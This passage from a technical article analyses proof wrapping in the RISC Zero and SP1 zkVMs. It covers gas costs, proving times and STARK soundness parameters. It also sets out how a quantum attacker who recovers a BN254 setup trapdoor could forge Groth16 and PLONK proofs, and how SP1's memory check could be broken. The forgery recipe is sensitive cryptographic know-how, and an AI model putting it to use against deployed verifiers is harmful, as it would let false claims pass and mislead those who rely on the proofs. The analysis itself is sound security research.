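PLONK avoids the second phase. Its setup publishes only the hidden powers of t, and a circuit's designer uses them to commit to the polynomials that describe the circuit. That step involves no secrets, so anyone can repeat it and confirm that the verification key belongs to the circuit. SP1's PLONK proofs rely on a public setup ceremony called Aztec Ignition. L2BEAT, a website that tracks Ethereum scaling projects, dates the ceremony to 2019 and says it had 176 participants. SP1 therefore needs no new trusted setup, and only in that sense is it true that PLONK doesn't require one, as Succinct's documentation says in one place. But the wrapping step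 takes the prover three to four times as much work with PLONK.

### Why Ethereum makes this worthwhile

Ethereum has had built-in operations for BN254 since 2017. According to Ethereum Improvement Proposals, which specify changes to Ethereum, the designers chose the curve because it suits this kind of proof and let them reuse components from the cryptocurrency Zcash. One operation takes a list of pairs of points and checks whether their pairings multiply to one. This operation is enough to check Groth16's equation, because moving e(A, B) to the other side turns the equation into such a check with four pairs.

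Salazar Cardozo and Williamson (2018), in *EIP-1108*, argued that the operations were overpriced because the underlying software had become faster, and Ethereum later lowered the prices. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *New gas cost proposal for EIP-7904* (2026) lists the current price of a pairing check as 45,000 gas plus 34,000 for each pair. Multiplying a BN254 point by a number costs 6,000 gas and adding two points costs 150. For an SP1 proof with five public inputs, the main costs are:

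| Item | Gas |
|---|---|
| Fixed charge for any transaction | 21,000 |
| Proof data: 260 bytes at 16 gas | 4,160 |
| Computing L: 5 × (6,000 + 150) | 30,750 |
| Pairing check: 45,000 + 4 × 34,000 | 181,000 |
| Total | 236,910 |

Succinct reports an actual figure of about 270,000 gas. The difference probably comes from receiving and hashing the guest program's public outputs, and from the contract's other code. Verifying an SP1 PLONK proof, which is about 868 bytes, takes around 300,000 gas.

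Sending the STARK to Ethereum directly would cost much more, mainly because of its size. A transaction normally costs 16 gas for each nonzero byte plus gas for its computation. But *Worst-Case Block Size and Calldata Repricing for Glamsterdam* gives a minimum of 40 gas per nonzero byte for transactions that consist mostly of data. A 217 kB RISC Zero proof therefore costs at least 8.7 million gas. 0xparti's estimate of just over a million gas for a 50 kB STARK now looks low, because the minimum for the data alone is two million.

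The computation could raise the gas cost further. The prover would first have to switch the last STARK to Keccak, a hash function built into Ethereum. Hashing a pair of hashes with Keccak costs 42 gas, so doing this 4,050 times would cost about 170,000 gas, though handling the data would add several times that. The verifier must also multiply about 8,800 opened values by random numbers from a larger field, which Ethereum has no built-in operation to do. At an assumed 200 to 1,000 gas each, these multiplications would cost 2 to 9 million gas. The whole check would then cost roughly 9 to 14 million gas, at least 30 times as much as SP1's Groth16 check.

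Submitting SP1's 1,316 kB compressed proof to Ethereum would use at least 53 million gas, which exceeds the limit of about 16.8 million for a single transaction.

The gap is likely to widen. In August 2026, Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* described a coming upgrade that changes several gas prices. According to Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the upgrade doesn't change the price of computation but raises the minimum price of data to 64 gas per byte. The 217 kB proof would then cost at least 13.9 million gas, while a Groth16 proof, at 260 bytes, is too small for the minimum to affect its cost.

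### How long wrapping takes

Cardinal Cryptography's *merkle-wrapping-with-risc0* (2024) timed each step on a laptop with an Intel i7-12800H processor and 16 GB of memory. The guest program was small enough to fit into one segment:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Prove the segment | 13.9 s |
| Lift | 12.2 s |
| Switch the hash function (identity_p254) | 41.2 s |
| Make the Groth16 proof | 25.9 s |

The last two steps are needed only for wrapping, and they took 72% of the total time. The hash switch, identity_p254, took longer than the Groth16 proof. Lift and identity_p254 each prove one run of the recursion circuit, so the slower hash function probably explains most of the difference in their times. For a long computation, wrapping would take a much smaller share of the time, because the prover wraps only once regardless of the number of segments.

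Verifying the 217 kB STARK took 12.4 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 milliseconds for the 256-byte Groth16 proof. Wrapping took the prover an extra 67 seconds and saved a laptop verifier 7 milliseconds. The wrapper therefore gives almost no benefit to someone who checks a proof once on an ordinary computer, and it reduces total computing time only after about 9,600 verifications.

These proving times, from April 2024, are now old. According to *sp1-sdk 6.3.0* on docs.rs, SP1 can run its Groth16 step on an NVIDIA graphics card, but the laptop test did not use one for RISC Zero's. Succinct's current documentation says PLONK wrapping adds about a minute and a half to the time for a compressed proof. Wrapping also needs a fairly large computer. *zkVM exploration*, a post on the forum of the blockchain project Anoma, recommends 32 GB of memory for SP1 and lists downloads of 2.82 GiB for the Groth16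 circuit and 1.09 GiB for PLONK.

More recent verification figures also show little benefit from wrapping outside a blockchain. In Starknet's 2025 benchmarks, even the slower of the two zkVMs' STARKs took only about a tenth of a second to check. In April 2026, zkmcu, a project that runs verifiers on microcontrollers, found that checking a BN254 Groth16 proof needed about 97 KB of memory and checking a STARK about 100 KB. Both fit on a chip with 128 KB, like those in cryptocurrency hardware wallets. However, the STARK proved only a short Fibonacci sequence, and a full zkVM proof of 200 kB or more would not fit into that memory all at once.

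### From zkBridge to today's users

Xie and colleagues used the wrapper to carry information between blockchains. Their software proved to Ethereum that validators on another blockchain, Cosmos, had signed a block. They estimated that checking the signatures directly would cost about 80 million gas, while checking the wrapped proof cost less than 230,000. Making the Groth16 proof took a quarter as long as making the inner proof. They didn't claim to have invented the pattern, and noted that several commercial systems were adopting it.

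RISC Zero first checked a wrapped proof on an Ethereum test network. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Proof*, Gafni put the cost at under $15 at the time and warned against using the system in production because the company hadn't yet held its ceremony. ZKsync, a family of blockchains that settle their transactions on Ethereum, also wraps its proofs. According to L2BEAT, ZKsync's newer prover, Airbender, merges STARKs in pairs, compresses the last one and wraps it in Fflonk, a variant of PLONK that takes less computation to verify. Airbender and its predecessor, Boojum, both use BN254 and the Aztec Ignition setup. Herodotus offers a Groth16 or PLONK wrapper for Stwo but says the code is still in development and unaudited.

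The developers of the zkVM Jolt planned a wrapper even though Jolt's proofs already used elliptic curves. a16z crypto's *Groth16 Recursion* estimated that the wrapper would reduce the gas needed to check a Jolt proof from about 2 million to 280,000, and called the technique "industry standard".

Wrapping is still optional. RISC Zero's *Shrink-Wrapping Proofs* says users who want a Groth16 proof must request it, and SP1 also leaves its proofs unwrapped by default. The proving service of Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, offers a compressed SP1 proof on its own and adds a Groth16 proof for use on Ethereum.

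## What a quantum computer could forge

The inner STARK has no known weakness against quantum computers, but wrapping it loses that advantage because the verifier never receives the STARK. The verifier checks only that three curve points satisfy the pairing equation, and takes this as evidence that the prover had a valid inner proof. Someone who can satisfy the equation another way can forge a wrapped proof without having an inner proof, breaking a hash function, or even running the program.

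A forger starts by choosing the public inputs. Suppose a developer wants to claim that it trained a model with a tenth of the compute it used. The developer combines the real identifier of the training program with the false output and hashes the two into a claim. It also enters the real control root, so the verifier's checks on the program and on the recursion root both pass. The developer then has to find points A, B and C that fit these inputs.

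### Why one secret number is enough

In terms of hidden numbers, the Groth16 equation is

AB = αβ + Lγ + Cδ

where L combines the public inputs and the Greek letters come from the verification key. The forger copies α and β from the key and uses them as A and B. The products AB and αβ then cancel, which leaves Lγ + Cδ = 0, or

C = −(γ/δ) · L

Anyone can compute the point L from the public inputs, and multiplying a curve point by a known number is easy, so the only secret the forger needs is the ratio γ/δ. For example, if the hidden numbers are α = 5, β = 7, γ = 3, δ = 10 and L = 20, then C = −6 and both sides of the equation equal 35. The same ratio works for every L, and therefore for every false statement.

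The attack zkSecurity describes on setups without a second phase is the special case γ = δ, where the attacker already knows that the ratio is 1. After a proper second phase, the ratio is a random number of about 254 bits.

A verifier might notice a proof whose first point is simply α. The forger can disguise it by choosing random numbers u and v and replacing the three points with

A′ = uA, B′ = B/u + vδ, C′ = C + uvA

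Both sides of the equation grow by uvAδ, so the proof still passes. A′ and B′ are now random points, as in a genuine proof, and only one C′ satisfies the equation for them. Groth proved that proofs made from the trapdoor have exactly the same distribution as proofs made from a witness, so no test of the three points can expose a forgery.

### One quantum computation per setup

The setup publishes the point δG, where G is the generator of the first group, because provers need it. zkSecurity explains that snarkjs sets γ to 1 and never changes it, so the missing ratio for a snarkjs key is 1/δ. Finding δ from G and δG is a single discrete logarithm problem. The number of ceremony contributors does not matter, because δ is the product of their secret numbers and the attacker solves for it directly.

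Shor's algorithm finds δ through the function f(a, b) = aG + b(δG). Raising a by δ and lowering b by 1 leaves the result unchanged, so the function repeats in a pattern that depends on δ. A quantum computer can evaluate f on a superposition of all pairs (a, b), and the quantum Fourier transform then extracts the pattern. Most of the computation consists of adding curve points.

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026) calls this an *on-setup attack*. Someone who steals bitcoins with a quantum computer has to solve a new discrete logarithm for each key, sometimes within the roughly ten minutes before the network records a transaction. An on-setup attack has no such deadline, and the attacker needs to run the quantum computer only once. An ordinary computer can then forge any number of proofs. The attacker could also sell the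 recovered number to people who have no quantum computer.

RISC Zero's control root is a public input, so one verification key can stay in use through many changes to lift and join. An attacker who broke that key once could forge proofs for every software version that relies on it. A new second phase would produce a new δ, but the attacker could repeat the computation.

An attacker could do more damage by recovering t, the secret number from the first phase. No polynomial H fits a false witness, but the verifier checks the polynomials only at t. Someone who knows t can divide the number U(t)V(t) − W(t) by the number Z(t) and use the result in place of H(t). This works for every Groth16 key built on the same first phase, and repeating only the second phase would not stop it.

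Such forgeries could go unnoticed for a long time. Babbush and colleagues give the example of Tornado Cash, a service that hides which deposit a withdrawal came from. A forger could drain its pool without anyone noticing until the balance reached zero. Many of the blockchains that settle on Ethereum have administrators who could pause withdrawals if they noticed a problem. An inspector who accepts a false claim about a private training run has no balance that would eventually reveal the forgery.

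### PLONK fails in the same way

Switching from Groth16 to PLONK offers no protection against a quantum computer, because PLONK's KZG commitments use the same kind of hidden number t. To commit to a polynomial f, the prover publishes the point F = f(t)G. To show later that f has the value y at a position z, the prover sends a point Q that hides the value at t of

q(X) = (f(X) − y) / (X − z)

This is a polynomial only if f(z) is y. The verifier uses a pairing to check that F − y = Q · (t − z), again in terms of hidden numbers. A prover who lies about y can't compute a suitable Q without knowing t. A prover who knows t can get one for any y by dividing the point F − yG by the number t − z.

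A PLONK verifier receives the values of the prover's polynomials at a random position and checks that they satisfy the circuit's constraints. A forger who knows t can commit to arbitrary polynomials, choose values that satisfy the constraints, and forge a proof of each one. The published parameters include the point tG, so recovering t takes one discrete logarithm.

A break affects every circuit that shares the setup. One quantum computation on the Aztec Ignition parameters would let an attacker forge SP1's PLONK proofs and those of both ZKsync provers.

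### Old proofs keep their secrets

A quantum computer would break the soundness of Groth16 but not its zero knowledge. Groth's definition of perfect zero knowledge allows the attacker unlimited computing power and even the trapdoor. The points A and B are random regardless of the witness, and together with the public inputs, they determine C. Two different sets of weights that satisfy the same public statement therefore produce proofs with the same distribution. Even an attacker who could solve every discrete logarithm on the curve could not tell from a proof which set was used.

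Someone can record an encrypted message today and read it once a quantum computer becomes available. a16z crypto's *Quantum computing and blockchains* argues that this makes quantum-resistant encryption urgent for data that must stay confidential for a long time, whereas signatures can move more deliberately. According to The Quantum Insider's *a16z Researcher Calls for Measured Quantum Security Shift, Not Panic* (2025), the researcher Justin Thaler puts zero-knowledge proofs in the same category as signatures, even when they use elliptic curves. A stored proof contains no secret to extract, and forgery becomes possible only once the quantum computer exists, so a proof that demonstrably dates from before then keeps its value.

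This protection covers only the proof. RISC Zero warns that whoever generates a proof can see the secret data. A developer that uses an outside proving service therefore has to send the service its weights and training data, and someone could record the transfer. If the transfer was encrypted using elliptic curves, anyone with the recording could later use a quantum computer to decrypt it and read the weights.

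### How large a quantum computer it would take

Qubits make errors far too often for a computation of this length. An error-corrected machine combines many *physical* qubits into one reliable *logical* qubit, so estimates include the number of each. They also include the number of *Toffoli gates*, three-qubit operations that account for most of the running time.

Most published estimates concern secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses for signatures. Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, assume a superconducting chip. IonQ, which builds quantum computers from trapped ions, based its estimate on its own design. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues assume cat qubits, a kind of superconducting qubit that their company, Alice & Bob, develops.

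| | Babbush and colleagues | IonQ | Pappalardo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| Hardware | superconducting | trapped ions | superconducting cat qubits |
| Logical qubits | 1,200 or 1,450 | 1,457 | 1,462 |
| Toffoli gates | 90 or 70 million | 39 million | 58 million |
| Physical qubits | under 500,000 | 19,397 | 29,588 |
| Time | 23 or 18 minutes | 25.7 days per attempt | 62 minutes |

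The three estimates give similar numbers of logical qubits but very different numbers of physical ones. Google's uses about 400 physical qubits per logical qubit, while IonQ's uses 13 and Alice & Bob's uses 20. Most of that gap comes from different assumptions about hardware.

Google's assumptions are the closest to existing devices. Google assumes a flat chip on which each qubit connects to four neighbours and one operation in a thousand fails, which is consistent with a scaled-up version of its own processors. It also assumes that the control system takes 10 microseconds to react to a measurement. A 50% overhead brings the time for each Toffoli gate to 15 microseconds, so 70 million of them take about 18 minutes. The best earlier estimate of this kind needed about 9 million physical qubits. Google withheld the circuits but published a zero-knowledge proof that it has them.

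More efficient error-correcting codes could bring Google's qubit count close to 100,000, according to Babbush and colleagues, but each qubit would need seven connections, some of them to distant qubits. Nobody has yet demonstrated this in superconducting devices, and Babbush's team thinks the larger, simpler chip is probably easier to build.

IonQ's estimate relies on codes of this more efficient type. Long-range connections are easier with trapped ions, because the machine can move the ions around. But the machine would be much slower. It would run 39 million Toffoli gates in 25.7 days, or about 57 milliseconds per gate, which is nearly 4,000 times as long as in Google's estimate. That would be far too slow to steal a bitcoin payment in transit, but someone attacking a trusted setup could easily wait a month.

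The design behind IonQ's estimate dates from April 2026. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing with Trapped Ions* (2026) used it for a much smaller example, factoring a 30-bit number in under a day, and IonQ then optimised it for elliptic curves. IonQ also sells quantum-resistant security products, so it has a commercial interest in stressing the threat. But its estimate includes a proved lower bound on the algorithm's probability of success, where earlier work used heuristic arguments.

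Alice & Bob's estimate depends on an unusual property of cat qubits. Qubits are subject to two kinds of error, bit flips and phase flips. Adding photons to a cat qubit makes bit flips exponentially rarer, while phase flips increase only linearly. Pappalardo and colleagues assume that bit flips never happen during the computation, so the machine only has to correct phase flips, which occur with a probability of 1 in 2,000.

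That is a demanding assumption. Breaking 2048-bit RSA would take almost eight hours, and the paper says a qubit would have to go about 100 years without a bit flip. Even a small benchmark that takes minutes would require about two months without one, far longer than anyone has measured. If bit flips happened about once an hour, an extra layer of error correction would roughly double the number of qubits for RSA, from 23,000 to 45,000. The figure for secp256k1, however, is a rough upper bound, because it is based on operations optimised for RSA.

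Circuits are improving as well. *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) discusses a circuit that adds two points on secp256k1 with 893 logical qubits and stays within Google's limit on Toffoli gates. It is a logical circuit, so it does not depend on hardware assumptions. Ivezic examines a claim that the circuit reduces the number of physical qubits by 25%. The number of logical qubits falls by 26%, from 1,200 to 893, but the physical machine would shrink by that much only if the rest of the machine shrank in proportion.

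AI systems now contribute to this work. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) had language models propose circuits while a separate program verified and scored them. One new circuit performs division modulo a prime, a resource-intensive step in adding curve points, and has a substantially better tradeoff between gates and qubits than earlier circuits.

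Hardware defects could push the qubit estimates back up. Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that a well-known estimate for breaking RSA with a million qubits assumes every qubit on the chip works. (A CRQC is a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, one large enough for such attacks.) Google's elliptic-curve estimate is based on a similar architecture, so defects would probably raise its qubit count too.

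### From secp256k1 to BN254

None of these estimates is for BN254. Babbush and colleagues say they made no rigorous estimate for it but expect the required resources to be "only moderately higher". BN254 uses numbers of almost the same length as secp256k1, but part of the extra computation probably comes from reducing them modulo the curve's prime. Reduction is faster for secp256k1 because its prime is very close to a power of two, while BN254's is not. BN254's second group has coordinates twice as long, but an attacker can work in the first group, where the setup publishes δG and tG.

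Even if breaking BN254 took several times as long as breaking secp256k1, it would still be practical, because the attacker can spend months on a published setup. For the same reason, a larger curve wouldn't help much. Babbush and colleagues estimate that breaking a 1,024-bit curve would take almost 5,000 logical qubits and about 64 times the running time. Under Google's assumptions, that is roughly a day.

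The hash functions in the inner proof would be much harder for a quantum computer to attack. The main quantum attack on them uses Grover's algorithm, which offers a far smaller speedup than Shor's. Babbush and colleagues calculated that even if a quantum computer could compute SHA-256 in a microsecond, which is impossibly fast, it would mine Bitcoin this way only as quickly as a conventional machine computing 0.25 trillion hashes per second, while one ordinary mining machine computes 110 trillion.

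### What existing machines can do

No existing quantum computer comes close to breaking either curve. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) reports that the machines built so far have hundreds to thousands of error-prone qubits, while the smallest estimate above requires more than 19,000, working together for 26 days. IonQ says it will produce a 10,000-qubit machine in 2027 and expects to have machines large enough for its secp256k1 estimate around 2028. These dates are the company's plans, and its estimate also depends on error correction that nobody has run at this scale.

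Small demonstrations may give little warning. Babbush and colleagues argue that progress comes in jumps, as engineers overcome one scaling problem after another, so a machine that breaks a 32-bit curve could soon be followed by one that breaks a 256-bit curve. They also think the first such machine might be discovered through blockchain thefts before anyone announces it. An attacker who used it only to forge proofs about private computations might not reveal the machine at all.

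### BN254 without a quantum computer

BN254 offers roughly 100 bits of security against ordinary computers. RISC Zero gives "99+" bits for its Groth16 step, compared with 96 for its RISC-V proofs and 99 for its recursion proofs. A general attack on a 254-bit curve takes about 2^127 operations, but the pairing lets an attacker move the discrete logarithm problem from the curve into a finite field with elements of 12 × 254 = 3,048 bits, where faster methods exist.

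RISC Zero bases its calculations on an attacker with a million high-end graphics cards, each computing 25 billion hashes per second. If each operation in the attack on BN254 took as long as one hash, this attacker would need about 1.6 million years to do 2^100 of them. That is out of reach, though 100 bits of security is less than the 128 that eth-act recommends for Ethereum. Google's quantum attack on secp256k1 takes between 2^26 and 2^27 Toffoli gates.

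## What the inner proof guarantees on its own

A verifier who doesn't want to rely on BN254 can ask for the STARK, about 220 kB for RISC Zero or 1.3 MB for SP1, and check it directly.

There may already be a reason to do this, before anyone has a large quantum computer. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reported on December 6 that the Foundation had urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their funds. The Foundation said that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system used by such privacy apps, but that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe. Tornado Cash uses Groth16 over BN254, as the RISC Zero and SP1 wrappers do. If the weakness is in the curve, rather than in another part of Tornado Cash such as its hash function, then RISC Zero's figure of "99+" bits no longer holds and wrapped proofs are already unsafe. Earlier that week, three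 US agencies had urged organisations to move to quantum-resistant cryptography faster, but officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Baird, 2026, *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps*).

What the verifier gets without the wrapper depends on the zkVM:

| | RISC Zero's STARKs | SP1 Hypercube's STARKs |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum-resistant | yes | no, because of the memory check |
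| Zero-knowledge | designed to be, but without a written proof | no |
| Security against ordinary computers | 96 bits, based on a conjecture | 98 bits, without that conjecture |

### What "quantum safe" means for RISC Zero

RISC Zero rates its two STARK provers, one for RISC-V programs and one for recursion, as quantum-safe, meaning that no known quantum attack breaks them. It rates its Groth16 step as not quantum-safe. A quantum computer would still help an attacker against the STARK provers, because Grover's algorithm speeds up the search for a false proof that passes by chance. If one attempt in 2^96 succeeds, an ordinary computer needs about 2^96 attempts and a quantum computer about 2^48 steps.

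Those steps have to run one after another. They would take about seven years even at one microsecond each, the impossibly fast speed that Babbush and colleagues assumed for SHA-256. A hundred quantum computers working together would be only ten times faster. Security against a quantum attacker is therefore below 96 bits, but the attack is still far harder than running Shor's algorithm on BN254.

The security argument also has to change, because a quantum attacker can evaluate a hash function on many inputs in superposition. eth-act notes that some designers aim for security under a version of the random-oracle assumption that accounts for this.

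### SP1's memory check

When one SP1 shard reads an address, it must get the value last written there, possibly by a much earlier shard. SP1 checks this with a multiset hash on an elliptic curve, as *SP1 V4 Turbo* (Roh and Rothblum, 2024) explains.

The prover keeps two logs of memory entries, each with an address, a value and a time. Every access puts the entry it found into the read log and the entry it leaves behind into the write log. Suppose address 5 starts with the value 7, and the program reads it at time 3 and overwrites it with 9 at time 8:

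| Event | Read log | Write log |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | (5, 7, 0) |
| Time 3: read 7 | (5, 7, 0) | (5, 7, 3) |
| Time 8: write 9 | (5, 7, 3) | (5, 9, 8) |
| End | (5, 9, 8) | |

Both logs contain the same three entries. If the prover claimed that the program read 4 at time 3, the read log would contain (5, 4, 0), which is not in the write log. The circuit also checks that each entry is older than the access that finds it, so a program can't read a value before it has been written.

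The logs of a long run are too large to compare entry by entry, so SP1 compares their multiset hashes. A log's multiset hash is computed by mapping each entry to a curve point and summing the points. Each shard can add up its own points, and a later step combines the totals.

To compute f, SP1 hashes the entry with Poseidon2 and uses the result as the point's x-coordinate. Only about half of all x-coordinates belong to a point on the curve, so the prover also includes an 8-bit number in the hash and varies it until the result is a valid x-coordinate. Each such x belongs to two points, (x, y) and (x, −y), which cancel when added. The circuit fixes the sign of y, because otherwise a cheating prover could subtract an entry instead of adding it.

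Other systems compare the logs using a random number from the verifier. In a published proof, that number comes from Fiat–Shamir, so the prover has to finish the run before it can start the memory check. With SP1's method, the prover can update the fingerprint while the program is running.

A cheater needs two different logs with the same fingerprint. Roh and Rothblum use an earlier proof that finding them is infeasible if discrete logarithms on the curve are hard to compute and f behaves like a random function. Their curve is defined over a degree-7 extension of a field with a 31-bit prime, so each coordinate is seven 31-bit numbers. The curve has about 2^217 points, so the best general attack takes about 2^108.5 operations. They estimated that two attacks that exploit extension fields would take 2^137 and 2^148 operations. The shortcut through a finite field that weakens BN254 doesn't work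 here because the corresponding field would be far too large.

None of this helps against Shor's algorithm. Every point on the curve is some multiple aG of a fixed point G, and a quantum computer could find the multiplier a for each memory entry. The fingerprint would then be a sum of integers modulo the number of points, and the cheater would only need a set of false entries with the right total. With two candidate values at each of 217 addresses, there are about as many combinations as points, so one of them probably works. The cheater would still have to search for it on an ordinary computer, but integers are much easier to search than curve points because they can be sorted and partly cancelled.

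This attack would take several hundred discrete logarithms, compared with one for a Groth16 setup. At 20 minutes each, roughly Google's estimate for secp256k1, 434 of them would take six days. Computing more logarithms would make the final search easier. A successful attacker could make the program read false values from its own memory, and so produce a passing proof of false outputs.

Recursion doesn't remove the problem. It proves that the fingerprints matched, which they would in a forgery too.

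Newer versions of SP1 still use this method. Roh and Rothblum described it for Turbo. Succinct says Hypercube uses a different prime and curve, again over a degree-7 extension, and has at least 100 bits of security against known attacks. The source code of *sp1-hypercube 6.2.2* defines the curve as y² = x³ + 45x + 41z³, where z is the element that generates the extension, and still adds the points into a running total. *Multiset hashing based on elliptic curves* discusses extensions of degree 6 and 8, which have simpler arithmetic, but Shor's algorithm also works on those curves. SP1 would need a different kind of memory check to become quantum-resistant.

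### What an unwrapped proof reveals

SP1's STARKs lack the zero-knowledge property of its wrapped proofs, so dropping the wrapper costs the prover some secrecy.

Each value that a STARK opens is a weighted sum of all the entries in a column. If a column has a million entries and the proof opens a hundred values, an outsider gets a hundred equations with a million unknowns. Those are normally far too few to reconstruct a model's weights, but enough to test a guess. Someone who suspects that a developer used a certain dataset, and who can repeat the computation, could calculate the same hundred values and compare them. The random bytes in the developer's commitment would prevent this only in the parts of the run that process them.

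A STARK needs three additions to hide its witness. First, the prover randomises each column's polynomial without changing its values in the table. If f is the column's polynomial and Z is the polynomial that is zero at every row's point, the prover commits to

f*(X) = f(X) + Z(X) · R(X)

where R is a random *masking polynomial*. The verifier only queries positions where Z is not zero. If R has at least as many coefficients as the number of values the proof reveals, then for any column and any revealed values, exactly as many choices of R fit as for any other column. The values therefore carry no information about f.

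The recursion table in the earlier size calculation has 2^18 rows and is queried 50 times. About 60 random coefficients per column would be enough to cover the 50 opened values and a few more at the extra random point. The prover can reserve 60 rows for them, or 0.02% of the table.

Second, the prover has to protect the folding rounds, which reveal values of a combination of all the columns. It can do this by adding one completely random polynomial to the combination before folding starts. Its coefficients come from the larger field, so adding it is equivalent to adding about four columns, or 2.5% of the table's 160.

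The last addition is a *salt*, random bytes that the prover adds to each row before hashing it. A Merkle path contains the hash of a neighbouring row that the proof doesn't open, and without a salt, an outsider could hash guesses for that row until one matches. With 32-byte salts, four trees and 50 queries, the proof grows by 6.4 kB, or 3%.

Hiding the witness therefore takes little work, but showing that nothing else leaks is difficult. RISC Zero says its system hides all inputs and witness data and "targets perfect zero-knowledge", the property that Groth proved for Groth16. But it hasn't written a mathematical argument that the system achieves this, and it urges users with critical privacy requirements to be cautious.

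### How many bits each query gives

The security level of a STARK depends mainly on its queries. Suppose a cheating prover commits to a list of values that differs from every low-degree polynomial at a fraction δ of its positions. A random query misses the differences with probability 1 − δ, so each query adds log₂(1/(1 − δ)) bits of security. A designer who can assume a larger δ needs fewer queries.

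How large δ can be depends on the *rate* ρ, the original length of a column divided by its encoded length. For RISC Zero's fourfold encoding, ρ is 1/4. There are three common choices for δ:

- **Unique decoding**, δ = (1 − ρ)/2. A list with fewer differences than this is close to only one low-degree polynomial.
- **The Johnson bound**, δ = 1 − √ρ. A list can be close to several polynomials, but only to a small number of them.
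- **Capacity**, δ = 1 − ρ. No larger value is possible, because some low-degree polynomial passes through any quarter of the values in a list.

Designers can also make each attempt at cheating more expensive through *grinding*. Before the prover learns the query positions, it must find a number that, hashed together with the proof so far, gives a result starting with 16 zero bits. An honest prover does this once, which takes about 65,000 hashes and a fraction of a second. A cheater has to do it again for every attempt, so it adds 16 bits of security. (Confusingly, eth-act uses the word "grinding" for the cheater's repeated attempts.)

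With a target of 100 bits, the queries have to provide the other 84:

| Choice of δ | Chance that a query misses | Bits per query | Queries needed | Data for the queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1/4 | 2 | 42 | 171 kB |
| Johnson bound | 1/2 | 1 | 84 | 341 kB |
| Unique decoding | 5/8 | 0.68 | 124 | 504 kB |

The last column uses the earlier figure of 4,064 bytes per query. Without grinding, the proof would need 8 more queries at capacity and 24 more for unique decoding.

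More queries raise the security level only up to a point, because a cheater can also succeed if the random multiplier used to combine columns happens to be a lucky one. In the unique-decoding case, the chance of this for two columns is at most the length of the encoded column divided by the size of the field. With 2^20 values in the encoded column and about 2^124 elements in the field, that gives 104 bits of security. The best bound near the Johnson limit was much weaker when researchers first proved these results in 2020, which may be why Succinct accepted the extra queries.

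### The conjectures that failed

A STARK combines its columns with random multipliers and tests the result, so using δ = 1 − ρ requires assuming that errors in different columns don't regularly cancel. The property that rules this out is called a *proximity gap*. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) roughly defines it this way: if enough combinations f + z · g of two lists are close to low-degree polynomials, then f and g must both be close to low-degree polynomials too.

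Researchers have proved this for δ up to the Johnson bound. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) notes that this bound is also the limit of the best known list-decoding results. Many projects assumed that the claim holds up to capacity, because assuming so halves the number of queries.

Three papers that appeared within a week in November 2025 showed that this assumption is false. One of them, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025), disproved three versions of it, which designers had used to justify FRI and its successors, including WHIR. The counterexamples are close to capacity, and most of the range between the Johnson bound and capacity is still open. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* explains that settling the rest is as hard as the long-standing problem in coding theory of determining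 how many errors an encoded message can have before the list of possible originals becomes too long.

The results removed an argument for the security of deployed systems but did not give attackers a way to forge proofs. According to zkSecurity, moving to the nearest parameters that nobody has ruled out increases proof size and verification time by at most 2–3%. Moving to proven security doubles both, consistent with the increase from 42 to 84 queries above. Proving time hardly changes in either case, because most of the prover's work depends on the rate.

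Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, was more pessimistic, warning that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security "might actually be 80". That loss is much larger than zkSecurity's 2–3% would suggest for this round of results. But Kadianakis argues more broadly that any conjecture could fail next, so designers should count only the bits they can prove. To help with this, the Ethereum Foundation made soundcalc, which estimates a zkVM's security from its parameters and the latest bounds.

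RISC Zero's figure of 96 bits of security assumes the *Toy Problem Conjecture*, which holds that the best known attack on STARKs is the best possible one. Under this conjecture, each of the 50 queries, at a rate of 1/4, adds almost two bits, which is close to the maximum. At the Johnson bound, the same queries would give only 50 bits. If an attack requiring that little computation existed, one of the graphics cards in RISC Zero's calculation could carry it out in about 12.5 hours. Nobody knows of such an attack, but current theorems don't rule it out. RISC Zero could close most of this gap by doubling the number of queries, which would add roughly 200 kB to each proof.

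SP1 Turbo also relied on the conjectures. Its queries were meant to provide 100 bits of security and grinding another 16, and Succinct says the combination still gives 100 bits conjecturally. Hypercube uses unique decoding, so the 2025 results don't affect it. L2BEAT lists Hypercube's proven security as 98 bits, based on soundcalc.

Even "proven" security rests on several assumptions. Succinct assumes that security doesn't fall as proofs pass through more recursion steps, and that the hash function Poseidon2 behaves like a random function. A recent attack on Fiat–Shamir works against some proof systems whose circuits are deep enough to compute the hash function that Fiat–Shamir uses. Succinct says it keeps SP1's circuit shallower than Poseidon2's to avoid this attack.

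Researchers are trying to raise the proven figures. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) surveys the problems that are still open. In August, the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) turned one of them into a public contest. Participants have AI agents search for better security bounds, and the proof checker Lean verifies every submission. A better bound would let designers prove the same security level with fewer queries.

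A bug can make all of these figures irrelevant. eth-act reports that Plonky3's FRI verifier had a critical flaw, although the theory behind it was sound. For high-stakes applications, Succinct recommends accepting proofs only from a list of approved provers, who provide a second check on the output. That doesn't help an inspector much when the prover is the company under inspection.

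## A confidential claim checked through a wrapped proof: Google's quantum circuits

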